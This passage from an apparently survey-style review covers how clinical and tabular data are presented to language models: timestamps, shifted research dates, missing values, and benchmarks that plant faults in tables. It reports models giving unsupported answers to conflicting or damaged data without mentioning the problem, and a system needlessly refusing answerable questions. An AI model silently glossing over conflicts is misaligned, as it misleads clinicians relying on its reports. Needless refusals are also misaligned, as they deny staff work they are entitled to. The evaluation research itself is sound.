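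| Method | Normalized error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Clock times | 0.064 | 14.80% |
| Minutes between events | 0.134 | 29.02% |
| Repeating the patient's last result | 0.090 | 17.64% |

If the range for potassium were 3 mmol/L, a normalized error of 0.064 would be about 0.19 mmol/L, and 0.134 would be about 0.40. Im and colleagues attribute the advantage to daily patterns, such as overnight fasting and routine morning blood tests. A model given only intervals would have to work out the time of day by adding up every interval since a known starting time.

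The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of clock times. The version with intervals did worse than simply repeating the last result, which suggests that something else was wrong with it. Im and colleagues put the clock markers before each event but the interval after it, so the model may have had to predict a value before it received the time since the previous event. The clock version also counted days since admission, so it included elapsed time as well as time of day. A fairer test would put both kinds of time in the same position relative to the event.

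The researchers also reshuffled events in the same ten-minute block each time during training, so that LabTOP couldn't learn a false order among them.

These results all depend on training with the markers. A general model given "Tuesday, 13h" in a prompt hasn't learned what that implies for the next potassium result at a particular hospital. In *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction*, Chen, Pekis and Brown (2025) also trained language models on timestamped medical events. Their models ranked cancer patients by survival 7.2% better than general language models did. But the training also taught the models about diseases and treatments, so the gain can't be attributed to timestamps alone.

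### Shifted dates in research data

Many medical experiments use records with false dates. To protect privacy, MIMIC shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, into years between 2100 and 2200. PhysioNet, which distributes the data, explains that intervals within one patient's record stay the same, so two measurements taken four hours apart are still four hours apart. Each patient's dates shift by a different amount, so two people admitted in 2130 may have been in the hospital years apart. The older version, MIMIC-III, also preserves the time of day, the day of the week and the season.

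The shift therefore preserves order, spacing and time of day but removes the connection to outside events. In one example from MIMIC's documentation, the year 2153 stands for 2008, 2009 or 2010, so a model can't infer from the date which treatments existed at the time. Ages can also be wrong. MIMIC-III sets the age of patients over 89 to 300 at their first admission, and a serializer that calculates age from the date of birth would include that false age in the text.

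Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, use a language model to check statements about a patient against the patient's notes. They tested their system on the records of 100 MIMIC-III patients, in which dates are shifted into the 2100s. They point out that such dates are unlike those in a model's training data and may cause abnormal behavior. They tried three layouts for the facts from the notes. The first put the facts in date order with the shifted dates, the second replaced the dates with times such as "4 days 15 hours ago", and the third had no dates and sorted the facts by relevance.

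No layout was clearly better, and the best results came with shifted dates and with no dates. Chung and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was insensitive to order and time. The test gives no evidence that shifted dates caused errors. But it is only weak evidence that they are harmless, because the researchers had no version with the real dates for comparison, and many of the statements, such as that a patient has a history of lung disease, can be checked without a date.

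MIMIC's shifted dates make little difference to LabTOP, which doesn't use the year. They could affect other experiments more, because a model that relies on calendar dates, as GLM-5.3-Flash did with the news, might behave differently on MIMIC than on a hospital's own records.

### When times change the answer

Times made little difference when the model could get what it needed from something else in the text. The basketball questions had a marked row, and Hegselmann and colleagues' serializer had already selected the latest values. When Huang and colleagues withheld the order of the news events, accuracy depended heavily on the times. A hospital that gives a model a sorted record may therefore get good answers without learning whether the model would notice a wrong date.

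Even when a record needs times, adding them won't help if the model can't use them. Adding dates to the list of first entries didn't help, although that list needed them more than any other version. LabTOP, which was trained on thousands of records with time markers, did benefit from them. Training may explain the difference, but the two systems also differ in design and task, and neither study tested the same model before and after training it to use times. The newest general models may already use dates better than the embedding models did.

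Models' ability to work out how much time has passed, as in the creatinine example at the start of this section, remains largely untested. None of the questions in *Put the World Back* required it, and the Stanford tasks didn't test it separately. A serializer can reduce the risk of error by doing the subtraction and printing "up 34 µmol/L in 41 hours" next to the two dated results.

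## Experiments on missing values

### Why a gap carries information

Doctors order tests for a reason, so whether a test is present or missing in a record partly reflects what the staff were worried about.

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) tested, without a language model, whether having a laboratory test predicts a patient's survival. The study used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals within one year and checked who was alive three years later. For 233 of 272 common tests, whether a patient had the test predicted whether they survived, regardless of the result and after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and more likely to survive for the other 22, which included tests that doctors usually order at routine checkups.

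White blood cell counts show how large the effect can be. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am unless a patient is sick, so the hour was a worse sign than an abnormal result. The interval between tests had a similar effect. Survival was 78.9% among patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, but above 95% among those with an abnormal count at least a year after theirs.

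Agniel and colleagues then compared predictions from the test result with predictions from its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test). Timing was more accurate for 118 of 174 tests. The hour of a blood test partly indicates whether the patient was in the hospital overnight, though the clinical setting explained only some of the association between timing and outcome. These patterns reflect testing practices at two hospitals in 2005 and 2006, and gaps in another hospital's records could mean something different.

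Ignoring the testing habits of medical staff can produce false findings. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to biology. Later work showed that the rhythm arose at least partly because staff tested sicker patients more often.

Leaving out patients with incomplete records doesn't solve the problem either. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients whom anesthesiologists rated class 4, for severe, life-threatening illness, had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients in class 1. A hospital that tested a language model only on its most complete records would be testing it on a group sicker than its patients overall.

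### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify gaps by what causes them. Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, give the standard definitions:

- Missing completely at random: the gap has nothing to do with the patient. For example, a technician drops a tube of blood.
- Missing at random: the gap depends only on other values in the data. For example, a clinic measures bone density only in women over 65, and the record includes age and sex.
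- Missing not at random: the gap depends on the missing value itself or on something outside the data. For example, a doctor orders a lactate test because a patient looks gray and confused, but nobody records how the patient looked.

The name "missing at random" is misleading, since the clinic's rule isn't random. The lactate values in the earlier example were also missing at random, because doctors ordered the test only for patients with low blood pressure. That is why knowing that a value was missing didn't improve the prediction.

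A serializer can change the kind of missing value a language model has to handle. If it omits a woman's age, her missing bone density test becomes a clue that she is probably under 65, and a model predicting hip fractures could use that clue.

### Four ways to write a gap

Suppose nobody has measured a patient's lactate. A serializer could handle this in four ways.

| Treatment | Text | Main risk |
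|---|---|---|
| Omit the field | (no line) | The reader may not realize that anything is missing |
| Write a marker | "Lactate: Not measured" | The text gets longer, and the reader may ignore the marker |
| Fill in an estimate | "Lactate: 1.4 mmol/L" | The estimate looks like a real result |
| Write a code | "Lactate: -999" or "Lactate: 0" | The reader may treat the code as a value |

Older databases often use codes such as -999 for missing values. A lactate of -999 is impossible, so a careful reader would recognize it as a code. Zero is a more dangerous code because it is often a real value. A pain score of 0 means no pain, and 0 late payments means a perfect credit history.

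Codes can also distort calculations. Suppose a patient has potassium results of 4.1 and 4.3 mmol/L, and a third result is missing. If the database stores the missing result as -999, the average is about -330, which is obviously wrong. If it stores the missing result as 0, the average is 2.8, which looks like a real and dangerously low potassium level. None of the experiments below tested codes, so how often language models make this mistake is unknown.

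### Markers and instructions in coronary care

Kobayashi and colleagues tested two ways of presenting missing values to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models data from the first 48 hours for each of 500 coronary care patients and asked for the probability that the patient would die in the unit. One version of the text omitted missing values, and the other listed them as "Not measured".

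The researchers also tried two instructions. The open-ended one told the model to analyze why values were missing and consider whether their absence was informative. The explicit one told the model that missing values reflect a clinician's decision that the patient is stable and that it should treat them as a protective sign.

The table gives the results for the 14-billion-parameter model without examples. The expected calibration error is the average difference between the predicted risk and the actual death rate in bands of patients grouped by predicted risk, weighted by the number of patients in each band.

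| Prompt | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values omitted | 0.533 | 0.260 |
| "Not measured" | 0.534 | 0.260 |
| Open-ended instruction | 0.568 | 0.283 |
| Explicit instruction | 0.426 | 0.177 |

Kobayashi and colleagues define two quantities to describe such results, where L is the average log loss:

representation gain = L(values omitted) − L(values marked as missing)

steering gain = L(no instruction) − L(instruction)

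A positive gain means the change helped. In theory, both gains measure how much closer the model's probabilities move to the true ones. The true probabilities are unknown, but they contribute the same amount to both losses, so their contribution cancels out in the subtraction. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the representation gain was −0.001. The steering gain was about −0.03 for the open-ended instruction and 0.11 for the explicit one.

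The marker therefore made the gap clear but not useful, a case of unused information. The open-ended instruction made predictions worse, and more so in Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. It raised that model's log loss from 0.640 with omission to 0.788, which is worse than the 0.693 a model would get by giving every patient a 50% risk. MedGemma, a version of the same model with extra medical training, did nearly as badly (0.763) and gained less from the explicit instruction than the general version did.

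#### Whether the model used the gaps

The explicit instruction might have helped because the model assigned lower risks to patients with more missing values. But the instruction also encouraged lower risk estimates in general, which alone could lower the log loss if the model had been overestimating everyone's risk.

Suppose 10% of the patients died and a model gave every patient a 39% risk. Its log loss would be 0.54 and its calibration error 0.29. If an instruction lowered every estimate to 28%, the log loss would fall to 0.42 and the calibration error to 0.18. Both improvements are close to the real ones, even though this model would still give every patient the same estimate.

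The paper doesn't report the death rate or an AUROC, either of which would help settle the question. If fewer than about 15% of the patients died, predicting the true death rate for every patient would have beaten 0.426. A sample response in the appendix suggests that the rate was lower than that. Responding to a prompt with examples, the model names only four example patients, numbered up to 43, as high-risk, although its list may be incomplete.

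The appendix also reports that, with the open-ended instruction, smaller models lowered their risk estimates and larger ones raised them, regardless of how many values were missing. A model that was using the missing values as information should have changed its estimate more for patients with more of them. But the explicit instruction may have worked differently.

Kobayashi and colleagues' best evidence that the explicit instruction led the model to use which values were missing is a comparison with logistic regression. For each patient, they measured how much indicators of missing values improved the regression's prediction and how much the explicit instruction improved the language model's. The same patients tended to benefit in both cases. Adding markers to the language model's text produced almost no such correlation.

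If the model lowered its predicted risk for all patients, that could explain some of this correlation, because predictions would improve for every survivor and worsen for every patient who died. If the indicators also improved the regression's predictions mainly for survivors, the two sets of improvements would overlap. A better test would keep the explicit instruction but shuffle the markers among patients at random. If the log loss fell just as much, the model wasn't using the pattern of missing values.

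The language model with the explicit instruction appears to have beaten the regression, which had a log loss of 0.518 with the indicators and was trained on the same kind of patients, but the comparison is doubtful. A standard logistic regression's average prediction matches the average risk in its training data, yet this one had a calibration error of 0.276. The researchers may have given deaths and survivals equal weight in training, which would push up every predicted risk.

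### Noticing a gap and using it

A model can take a missing value into account only if it detects that the value is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested detection on its own. They removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave models both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. A short conventional program could do this perfectly. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%.

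The researchers also ran the reverse test on three of the models, inserting lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. When lines were removed, they were less accurate if fewer were missing, so they may overlook a single important gap in a patient record.

Fu and colleagues then marked each gap, either with the words "missing line" or with a row of underlines. The average F1 scores were:

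| Model | No mark | Underlines | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 46.5% | 52.1% |

They suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others. A deleted line leaves no token to relate to, and a marker supplies one. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because markers also make the task easier by letting the model look up the line that belongs at each one instead of comparing two long texts. The models are all from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

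A hospital's prompt normally has no complete version to compare it with, so a model needs medical knowledge to recognize which tests could have been included. Models have some of this knowledge. *Mind the data gap* (Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) includes a response from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, about a 42-year-old patient. The model inferred that doctors hadn't measured lactate because they didn't suspect severe sepsis, and that missing blood gas results meant the patient was probably breathing normally. Yet its estimates of the chance of a long stay were all between 30% and 35%.

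That study tested ten models, including GPT-5, on predicting death, long stays and readmission for 5,000 patients in MIMIC-IV. Markers and an open-ended instruction had inconsistent effects. GPT-OSS-20B's predictions improved for long stays and got worse for deaths. Qwen3-14B's calibration error rose by more than half when the prompt included the instruction.

Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that these changes tend to help larger models and hurt smaller ones, but none of the effects of size was statistically significant. The coronary care results don't fit that conclusion either, because the open-ended instruction lowered the smallest model's calibration error from 0.544 to 0.470 and raised the largest model's from 0.297 to 0.336.

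### Learning what a gap means

How much a missing test result should change a patient's estimated risk depends on how often doctors at that particular hospital skip the test and what happens to the patients who don't get it. Knowing why doctors skip the test isn't enough to estimate this, and a model can learn it only from records that include patients' outcomes.

The coronary care study tested this by adding 20 or 50 examples from the same unit to the prompt. The calibration errors were:

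| Model and prompt | No examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, values omitted | 0.544 | 0.479 | 0.427 |
| 4B, "Not measured" | 0.539 | 0.419 | 0.319 |
| 4B, explicit instruction | 0.446 | 0.248 | 0.145 |
| 14B, values omitted | 0.260 | 0.338 | 0.284 |
| 14B, "Not measured" | 0.260 | 0.330 | 0.268 |
| 14B, explicit instruction | 0.177 | 0.291 | 0.239 |
| 32B, values omitted | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.258 |
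| 32B, "Not measured" | 0.285 | 0.301 | 0.272 |
| 32B, explicit instruction | 0.225 | 0.231 | 0.206 |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the marker made almost no difference without examples but lowered the error by 0.108 with 50 examples. With 50 examples, the open-ended instruction also worked almost as well as the explicit one (0.157 compared with 0.145), so explaining what a gap meant may no longer have been necessary.

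The larger models didn't follow this pattern. Adding 20 examples made the 14-billion-parameter model worse with every prompt, and 50 didn't fully reverse the decline, although Kobayashi and colleagues describe a consistent improvement with more examples. According to the appendix, larger models also became too confident about some patients who died when the prompt included examples. Even the smallest model's improvement may not come from the missing values, since examples also show roughly how many patients die.

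Logistic regression gives clearer evidence that these gaps were informative. With the full set of patients for training, adding indicators for missing values lowered its log loss from 0.579 to 0.518, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. With only 50 patients, the improvement was smaller (0.581 to 0.546) and could be due to chance. If 50 patients are too few for a simple regression to learn reliably what the gaps mean, they may also be too few for a language model.

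In the regression in *Mind the data gap*, a missing bicarbonate test lowered the predicted risk of death, while a missing oxygen saturation raised it. The individual weights are hard to interpret because some tests are usually done together. For example, a missing red cell count lowered the predicted risk and a missing hematocrit raised it, but both come from the same blood count, so the two weights partly cancel out. Still, a single rule for all gaps, such as an instruction to treat them as signs of stability, would probably be wrong for some tests.

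Kwon, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *Mind the Missing*, used training to solve this problem. Their system, VITAL, keeps a language model unchanged and trains other components around it. One component converts vital signs into a form that the language model can process, using a word in place of each missing measurement. The word "Missing" gave better predictions than "Null" or unrelated words. For laboratory tests, the system uses a "Not measured" token, which has no meaning until training adjusts the numbers that represent it to help predict the outcome.

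VITAL's AUROC was 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's on two public datasets. Its advantage was larger, 4.4 and 3.4 points, on a measure based on precision and recall that gives more weight to finding the patients who have the outcome. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the markers, because the earlier methods differed from VITAL in many other ways. The comparison between words tests only the choice of word, but in a system whose other components had adapted to that word, so "Missing" may not have the same advantage in an ordinary prompt.

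### Filling the gap with an estimate

Imputation means replacing a missing value with an estimate. The simplest method uses the column's average, or the most common value if the column contains categories.

*JoLT* (Shysheya, Bronskill and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with omission. The researchers prompted a language model with example rows with known outcomes, followed by a new row, and asked it to predict the new row's outcome. The two datasets described wines and cars. The researchers deleted 10% to 40% of the values completely at random, in both the examples and the new rows.

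When values were labeled with their column names, omission and imputation performed almost identically on the wine data, and omission did better on the car data. Without column names, imputation did better, probably because omitting a value from an unlabeled list shifts every value after it, so the model can't match values to columns.

This is good evidence that a labeled list doesn't need estimates to fill its gaps. But it doesn't cover informative missingness, because the values were deleted at random and their absence carried no information about the outcome. In a hospital, imputation would hide that nobody ordered the test, a fact that carried 0.064 bits of information in the earlier lactate example. A conventional method trained on many patients might learn to recognize the column average as a sign of a gap, but a language model reading one patient's record would get only a normal-looking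 lactate of 1.4.

#### Estimates from language models

A hospital could also ask a language model to estimate the missing values. Mangussi and colleagues tested five models on 20 real datasets and nine synthetic ones, after deleting 5% to 20% of the values. They compared the models with conventional methods, including MICE, which repeatedly predicts each column from the others, and missForest, which uses decision trees. They reported the typical error as a fraction of each column's range. The table averages the results over the amounts of missing data. Its "not at random" columns show the results when the researchers mostly deleted high values.

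| Method | Real data, completely at random | Real data, not at random | Synthetic data, completely at random | Synthetic data, not at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.169 | 0.322 | 0.208 | 0.422 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.172 | 0.358 | 0.225 | 0.433 |
| missForest | 0.217 | 0.437 | 0.188 | 0.425 |
| MICE | 0.226 | 0.447 | 0.169 | 0.429 |

The two language models were more accurate than the conventional methods on real data but not on synthetic data. Mangussi and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models learned from the internet. They had asked Gemini to suggest the real datasets because it would probably suggest ones from its training data. The models may therefore have memorized some of the deleted values.

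The models may instead have used general knowledge, such as how blood pressure usually changes with age. The experiment can't separate this explanation from memorization, because the synthetic data had neither familiar rows nor real-world meaning. The difference matters to a hospital, since only general knowledge would help with patients' private records.

Even the best estimates had large errors. If potassium values in a dataset had a range of 3 mmol/L, an error of 0.322 would be almost 1 mmol/L. That could turn the 67-year-old woman's dangerous 5.9 into a normal 4.9.

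The prompt also prohibited placeholders such as "NaN" (not a number) and "?", so the models had to invent a number for every gap. Mangussi and colleagues measured hallucination by how often a model failed to return a valid table, so a wrong number in the right format counted as a success. GPT-4.1 Nano failed in 14.94% of cases. Gemini and Claude never failed, and Mangussi and colleagues report that these two showed no evidence of hallucination. The study therefore shows how accurate the invented values were when the models had to supply them, but not how often models invent values when they could leave a gap.

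### Why the results differ

Markers helped greatly in *AbsenceBench* but did almost nothing for the larger models in coronary care, mainly because the tasks differed. Models in *AbsenceBench* had to identify what was missing, so marking the gap gave away much of the answer. In coronary care, the model also had to decide how much a missing test should change the estimated risk of death. GPT-OSS-20B's response about the 42-year-old suggests that this step is the difficult one, since the model explained the gaps sensibly but barely changed its estimate.

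Logistic regression and VITAL were trained on patients with known outcomes, so they could learn how much weight to give each gap. The Qwen3 models had to rely on general medical knowledge, at most 50 examples or an instruction about which way to adjust. This difference in training probably explains more of the disagreement than the wording of the marker does, although no study compared the same language model before and after training on records with gaps.

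*JoLT* found that omission was harmless because the deleted values were missing completely at random. The coronary care study also found little difference between omission and markers, but there the regression showed that the gaps carried information, and the larger models failed to use it in either format. A hospital that saw equal scores for the two formats couldn't tell which explanation applied without training a simple model on its own gaps.

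A hospital's knowledge of why values are missing can also go out of date. If the hospital began measuring lactate in every patient on admission, a missing result would no longer suggest that the doctor thought the patient was stable. It might mean that the laboratory had lost the sample, and a model still following the explicit instruction would lower its estimate of the patient's risk for no reason.

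## Tests with faults planted in the data

Suppose the 67-year-old woman's record contains two potassium results for the same blood sample, 5.9 and 4.9 mmol/L, and nothing shows which is correct. A model that reports either one as her potassium is guessing. If the only change to the original record is that the potassium line moves to the end, the model should give the same answer as before.

Researchers can create both situations on purpose by taking a question that a table answers and changing the table. Some changes damage the evidence, so the model should decline to answer or ask for clarification. Others rewrite the table without changing its meaning, so the answer should stay the same. In most of these tests, the model can run its own code on the data, so it doesn't depend on text that a serializer prepared.

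### Damaged and rewritten tables

*TrustDABench* contains 2,340 such cases, made from existing data analysis questions about spreadsheets and CSV files. Seven kinds of change damage the evidence:

| Change | Cases |
|---|---|
| Remove a column that the question needs | 396 |
| Blank out values that the question needs | 282 |
| Give two different columns the same name | 208 |
| Add a value that contradicts another | 148 |
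| Remove data needed only at a late step of the analysis | 121 |
| Remove one of several files | 32 |
| Remove sheet names or headings that show what values refer to | 18 |

The other 1,135 cases use 12 kinds of harmless change, such as shuffling the rows, replacing a column name with a synonym, or splitting one table into several linked files.

Language models chose and made the changes. A program checked the edited files, and another language model checked whether the question still had an answer. The paper describes this last check as independent of the construction records, but the published prompt for damaged tables includes the planned change and the expected answer. A panel of ten experts then reviewed the cases and kept those that received at least 90% of votes as valid, which removed about 14% of the cases.

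A language model judges each response to the damaged tables. A response scores 1 if it declines to answer or asks for clarification, as long as it also gives the right reason and states no result. It scores 0.5 if it recognizes the problem but still gives a speculative or substitute answer, and 0 otherwise. The refusal score is the average, so 13 full and 20 partial refusals in 100 cases give 23%.

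For the harmless changes, the failure rate is

(changed tables answered wrongly) / (all changed tables),

counting only questions that the model answered correctly with the original table. Eight models took the test, each with tools for opening the files and running code. The table averages their results over the two sets of source questions.

| Model | Refusal score (higher is better) | Failure rate (lower is better) |
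|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.9% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 13.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.5% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6.0% | 16.8% |

GPT-5.5 had the best refusal score, but it failed to give a valid refusal for 67% of the damaged tables in one set and 70% in the other. Five other models handled harmless changes better, so a hospital couldn't predict either score from the other.

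### Why conflicting data rarely stopped a model

Across all eight models, the refusal score was 16.5% when the researchers had deleted information and 0.46% when they had added a conflict. Each model was given 356 conflict cases, so the lower score is equivalent to about 13 full refusals in 2,848 responses.

A likely reason is that a program often fails when a column is missing but runs normally when two values disagree. In one case, a spreadsheet of staff evaluations had two columns named "Total Score". The Python library pandas automatically renamed one of them "Total Score.1". GPT-5.5 compared the columns and found that they differed in 399 rows. It then chose the column without the suffix, because that one was "explicitly named" Total Score, and reported that 58.48% of the staff were high performers. Its answer didn't mention the other column, which would have given 69.79%.

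In another case, a sales ledger listed the same batch of range hoods twice, with quantities of 43 and 25. The correct total was either 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which entry was right, but Claude Sonnet 5 added both and answered 1,176. A program that averaged the woman's two potassium results would make a similar mistake, returning 5.4 when the true value was 5.9 or 4.9.

*AgentCheck* (2026) found that all five AI agents it tested did worst when external tools returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. The best agent scored 29 out of 40 on these faults. When a tool returned 2011 census data for a question about India's current population, three agents reported the old figure as current, although the data included the year.

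Models in *TrustDABench* usually gave no warning about problems in the data. In one of the two question sets, 3,695 responses contained no valid refusal, and about three-quarters of these gave an unsupported answer without mentioning a problem. In some of the others, the model recognized that the data was insufficient but answered anyway. Prompts that warned about possible faults raised the refusal score, especially for stronger models, but the score remained low.

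### Which harmless changes caused errors

Shuffling rows or columns and replacing column names with synonyms did little harm. For every model, the most harmful change was adding rows labeled in the table as something other than observations, such as totals or simulated records. A hospital's laboratory table might contain quality-control samples, which a program will include in an average unless someone filters them out. For seven of the eight models, the next most harmful change was moving data between the sheets of a workbook.

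Some failures reflect the model's ordinary inconsistency. A model that answers every question correctly 95% of the time would get 5% of them wrong on a second attempt, even if the table hadn't changed. Comparing kinds of change avoids most of this problem. The group with added rows failed 2.8 times as often as the simplest group, which included shuffling, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the harm.

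The test offers little evidence about units. Only 15 cases involved a unit conversion, and the paper shows their failure rate only in a plot. The rate would be imprecise even if the paper stated it, because each case changes it by about 7 percentage points. The researchers also changed the unit label whenever they converted the values, so these cases test whether a model reads a unit that is present.

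### Faults that a model can repair

Refusing isn't always the right response to a fault. If a patient's BMI is missing, a model can calculate it from height and weight. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested this kind of repair with 2,980 pairs of tables and questions. Twelve data scientists supplied 53 questions about real tables, on subjects ranging from taxi trips to heart disease. Other experts wrote programs that added one of five kinds of fault to at most 10% of a table's rows:

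- missing values
- bad values, such as −1 or "TEST"
- outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220
- inconsistent formatting, such as "22 lbs" and "22 pounds"
- logical contradictions, such as a trip that ends before it starts

The correct answer was the one obtained from the repaired table. Where nobody could work out the true value, the repair was to drop the row. The prompt listed all five kinds of fault and included an instruction to correct or discard flawed data.

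The main comparison used 313 of the pairs, with tables of ten columns and about 8,000 tokens. Every model received the whole table as text, and in the "with code" condition it could also analyze the table in Python. The accuracy of three of the nine models was:

| Model | No fault | Missing | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no code | 83.0% | 49.1% | 58.5% | 56.2% | 73.6% | 32.1% |
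| o4-mini, with code | 100% | 50.9% | 54.7% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with code | 84.9% | 73.6% | 54.7% | 64.6% | 73.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1, with code | 98.1% | 37.7% | 41.5% | 60.4% | 73.6% | 30.4% |

With code, o4-mini answered every question about the clean tables correctly, so it could do the calculations. Its accuracy fell by 59 percentage points when the tables contained contradictions. Code helped greatly with outliers but hardly at all with missing values.

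One reason is that the models often dropped incomplete rows as a routine step, without working out what was wrong. o4-mini with code was right 67.6% of the time when dropping rows was the correct repair, but only 44.8% of the time when it had to work out or replace a value.

With code, neither the length nor the width of the table made much difference to accuracy. Without it, accuracy fell as tables grew and was close to zero at 16,000 tokens. For tables with the same number of tokens, models without code did better when there were fewer, wider rows, because they tended to work through the table row by row.

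#### When dropping a row is wrong

The two benchmarks can score the same behavior differently. In one *TrustDABench* case, one of 21 suppliers had no transaction amount. A Gemini model averaged the other 20, and the benchmark counted this as a failure because the model should have reported that an exact average was impossible. Under Gu and colleagues' rules, dropping a supplier whose amount nobody could recover would have been correct.

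The question in that case asked about "records with transaction data", which arguably excludes the supplier with no amount. Many analysts would report the average of 20 and note the missing amount, but that answer would earn at most half a point. Some of the low refusal scores may therefore reflect a strict rule about missing data. That rule can't explain the near-zero scores for conflicts, where the models often had to choose between two values with no basis for doing so.

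### Newer models and marked faults

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same 313 pairs in August and September 2026. With code, GPT-5 Mini answered 56.9% correctly and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 59.7%, including the tables with no fault. The 2025 results for o4-mini work out to about 68% overall. Both newer models are smaller versions built for speed and low cost, and DeepSeek ran with its thinking mode off, so their lower scores don't show that models in general have failed to improve.

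The study also separated finding a fault from fixing it. Human reviewers identified the faults in 154 tables and decided how to repair them. The models then answered questions about three versions of each table: the faulty original, a copy with each relevant error marked, and a copy with the repairs already made. Their accuracy with code was:

| Model | Faulty table | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
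|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |

Marking the errors raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, though each gain could be due to chance. Repairing them added another 39 to 59 points. The marks indicated where the faults were but not how to handle them. Similarly, missing-value markers alone helped the larger models only a little in coronary care.

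Finding the faults was also difficult, and success depended on the order of the rows. When GPT-5 Mini read a table without code, it found every relevant faulty row in 43.9% of cases if those rows were near the top and 60.6% if they were near the bottom. With code, the difference was only 3 points and could be due to chance. A model can therefore give the same answer after a table's rows are shuffled but find different errors.

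Zhang and colleagues used this result to design a remedy. The model inspected five shuffled copies of the table, then received a combined list of suspected errors and detailed instructions for handling them. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 18.5 points in five models, though the smallest gain, for GPT-5 Mini, was uncertain.

### What direct access to the data changes

A model that can open the original file isn't limited to what a serializer keeps, but it can still miss facts it never requests, as can agents that query a database in steps. If its program prints only the first five rows, the model won't see a contradiction in row 300. The software can also change what the model reads, as pandas did when it renamed the duplicate column.

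In many of the failures above, the model had all the evidence it needed. GPT-5.5, for example, counted the 399 conflicting rows and then ignored them. These are cases of unused information, which a better serializer wouldn't have prevented. A hospital that gives a model access to its database would still need checks for conflicts and implausible values.

Automatic checks can reduce silent errors, in which an answer is wrong without any warning. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes a system that inspects source data and checks each transformation as an agent runs its analysis. Of the substantive answers the system returned, 28.1% contained a silent error, compared with 41.8% for a strong existing agent.

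A model can't detect a fault if the evidence for it is in data the model doesn't receive. In *SARC-DQ*, Besanson (2026) gave four Claude models a simulated stock-ordering task in which some prices were out of date. The prices looked normal, and their dates were in metadata that the models didn't receive. About 60% of the affected cases led to a materially wrong order, across models from the cheapest, Haiku 4.5, to the most expensive, Fable 5. None of the models flagged a problem. A simple program that could read the dates caught every stale price, but it missed a change of unit because it had no rule for units.

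### Counting needless refusals

A model could get a high refusal score by refusing too often. Neither *TrustDABench* score would reveal excessive refusals on the original tables. The refusal score uses only damaged tables, and the failure rate leaves out any question that the model didn't answer correctly at first, including those it refused.

*MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, shows why tests should include both answerable and unanswerable questions. In one run, a system correctly refused all 10 unanswerable questions but also refused 18 of the 90 answerable ones. About half of its needless refusals came after it had found supporting evidence, which suggests that its instructions were too strict.

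The harm from unnecessary refusals depends on how common real faults are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 questions to a hospital's system are unanswerable. A system that refused all 100 of them, along with 20% of the other 9,900, would refuse 2,080 questions. Fewer than 5% of those refusals would be justified, so staff would probably learn to ignore them.

False alarms are also common when models look for faults. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen Plus on 13 tables in which reviewers had found no error that affected the answer. The model still reported at least one faulty row in about 65% of single inspections, although 13 tables are too few for a precise estimate. Because models can raise false alarms, *AbstentionBench* (2025), a general test of when models should decline to answer, includes answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones.

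A test that uses only faulty data can also favor a model that ignores the data. In an early trial by Besanson, Claude Sonnet 5 barely adjusted its orders to the price, so stale prices caused none of the errors the study was counting. Its orders were poor even when the prices were correct. With clearer instructions, it followed the prices closely, and stale prices then led to wrong orders 42% of the time.

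Refusals are hard to score. In *MARO*, a language model's labels for refusals agreed with human verdicts in only 45 of 80 unanswerable cases. Scoring was easier in *TrustDABench* because the judge received the correct reason for refusing, but some of its borderline scores could still be wrong. Such errors are unlikely to explain the difference between 16.5% and 0.46%. Gu and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring a specific answer that a program could check.

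### How planted faults differ from real ones

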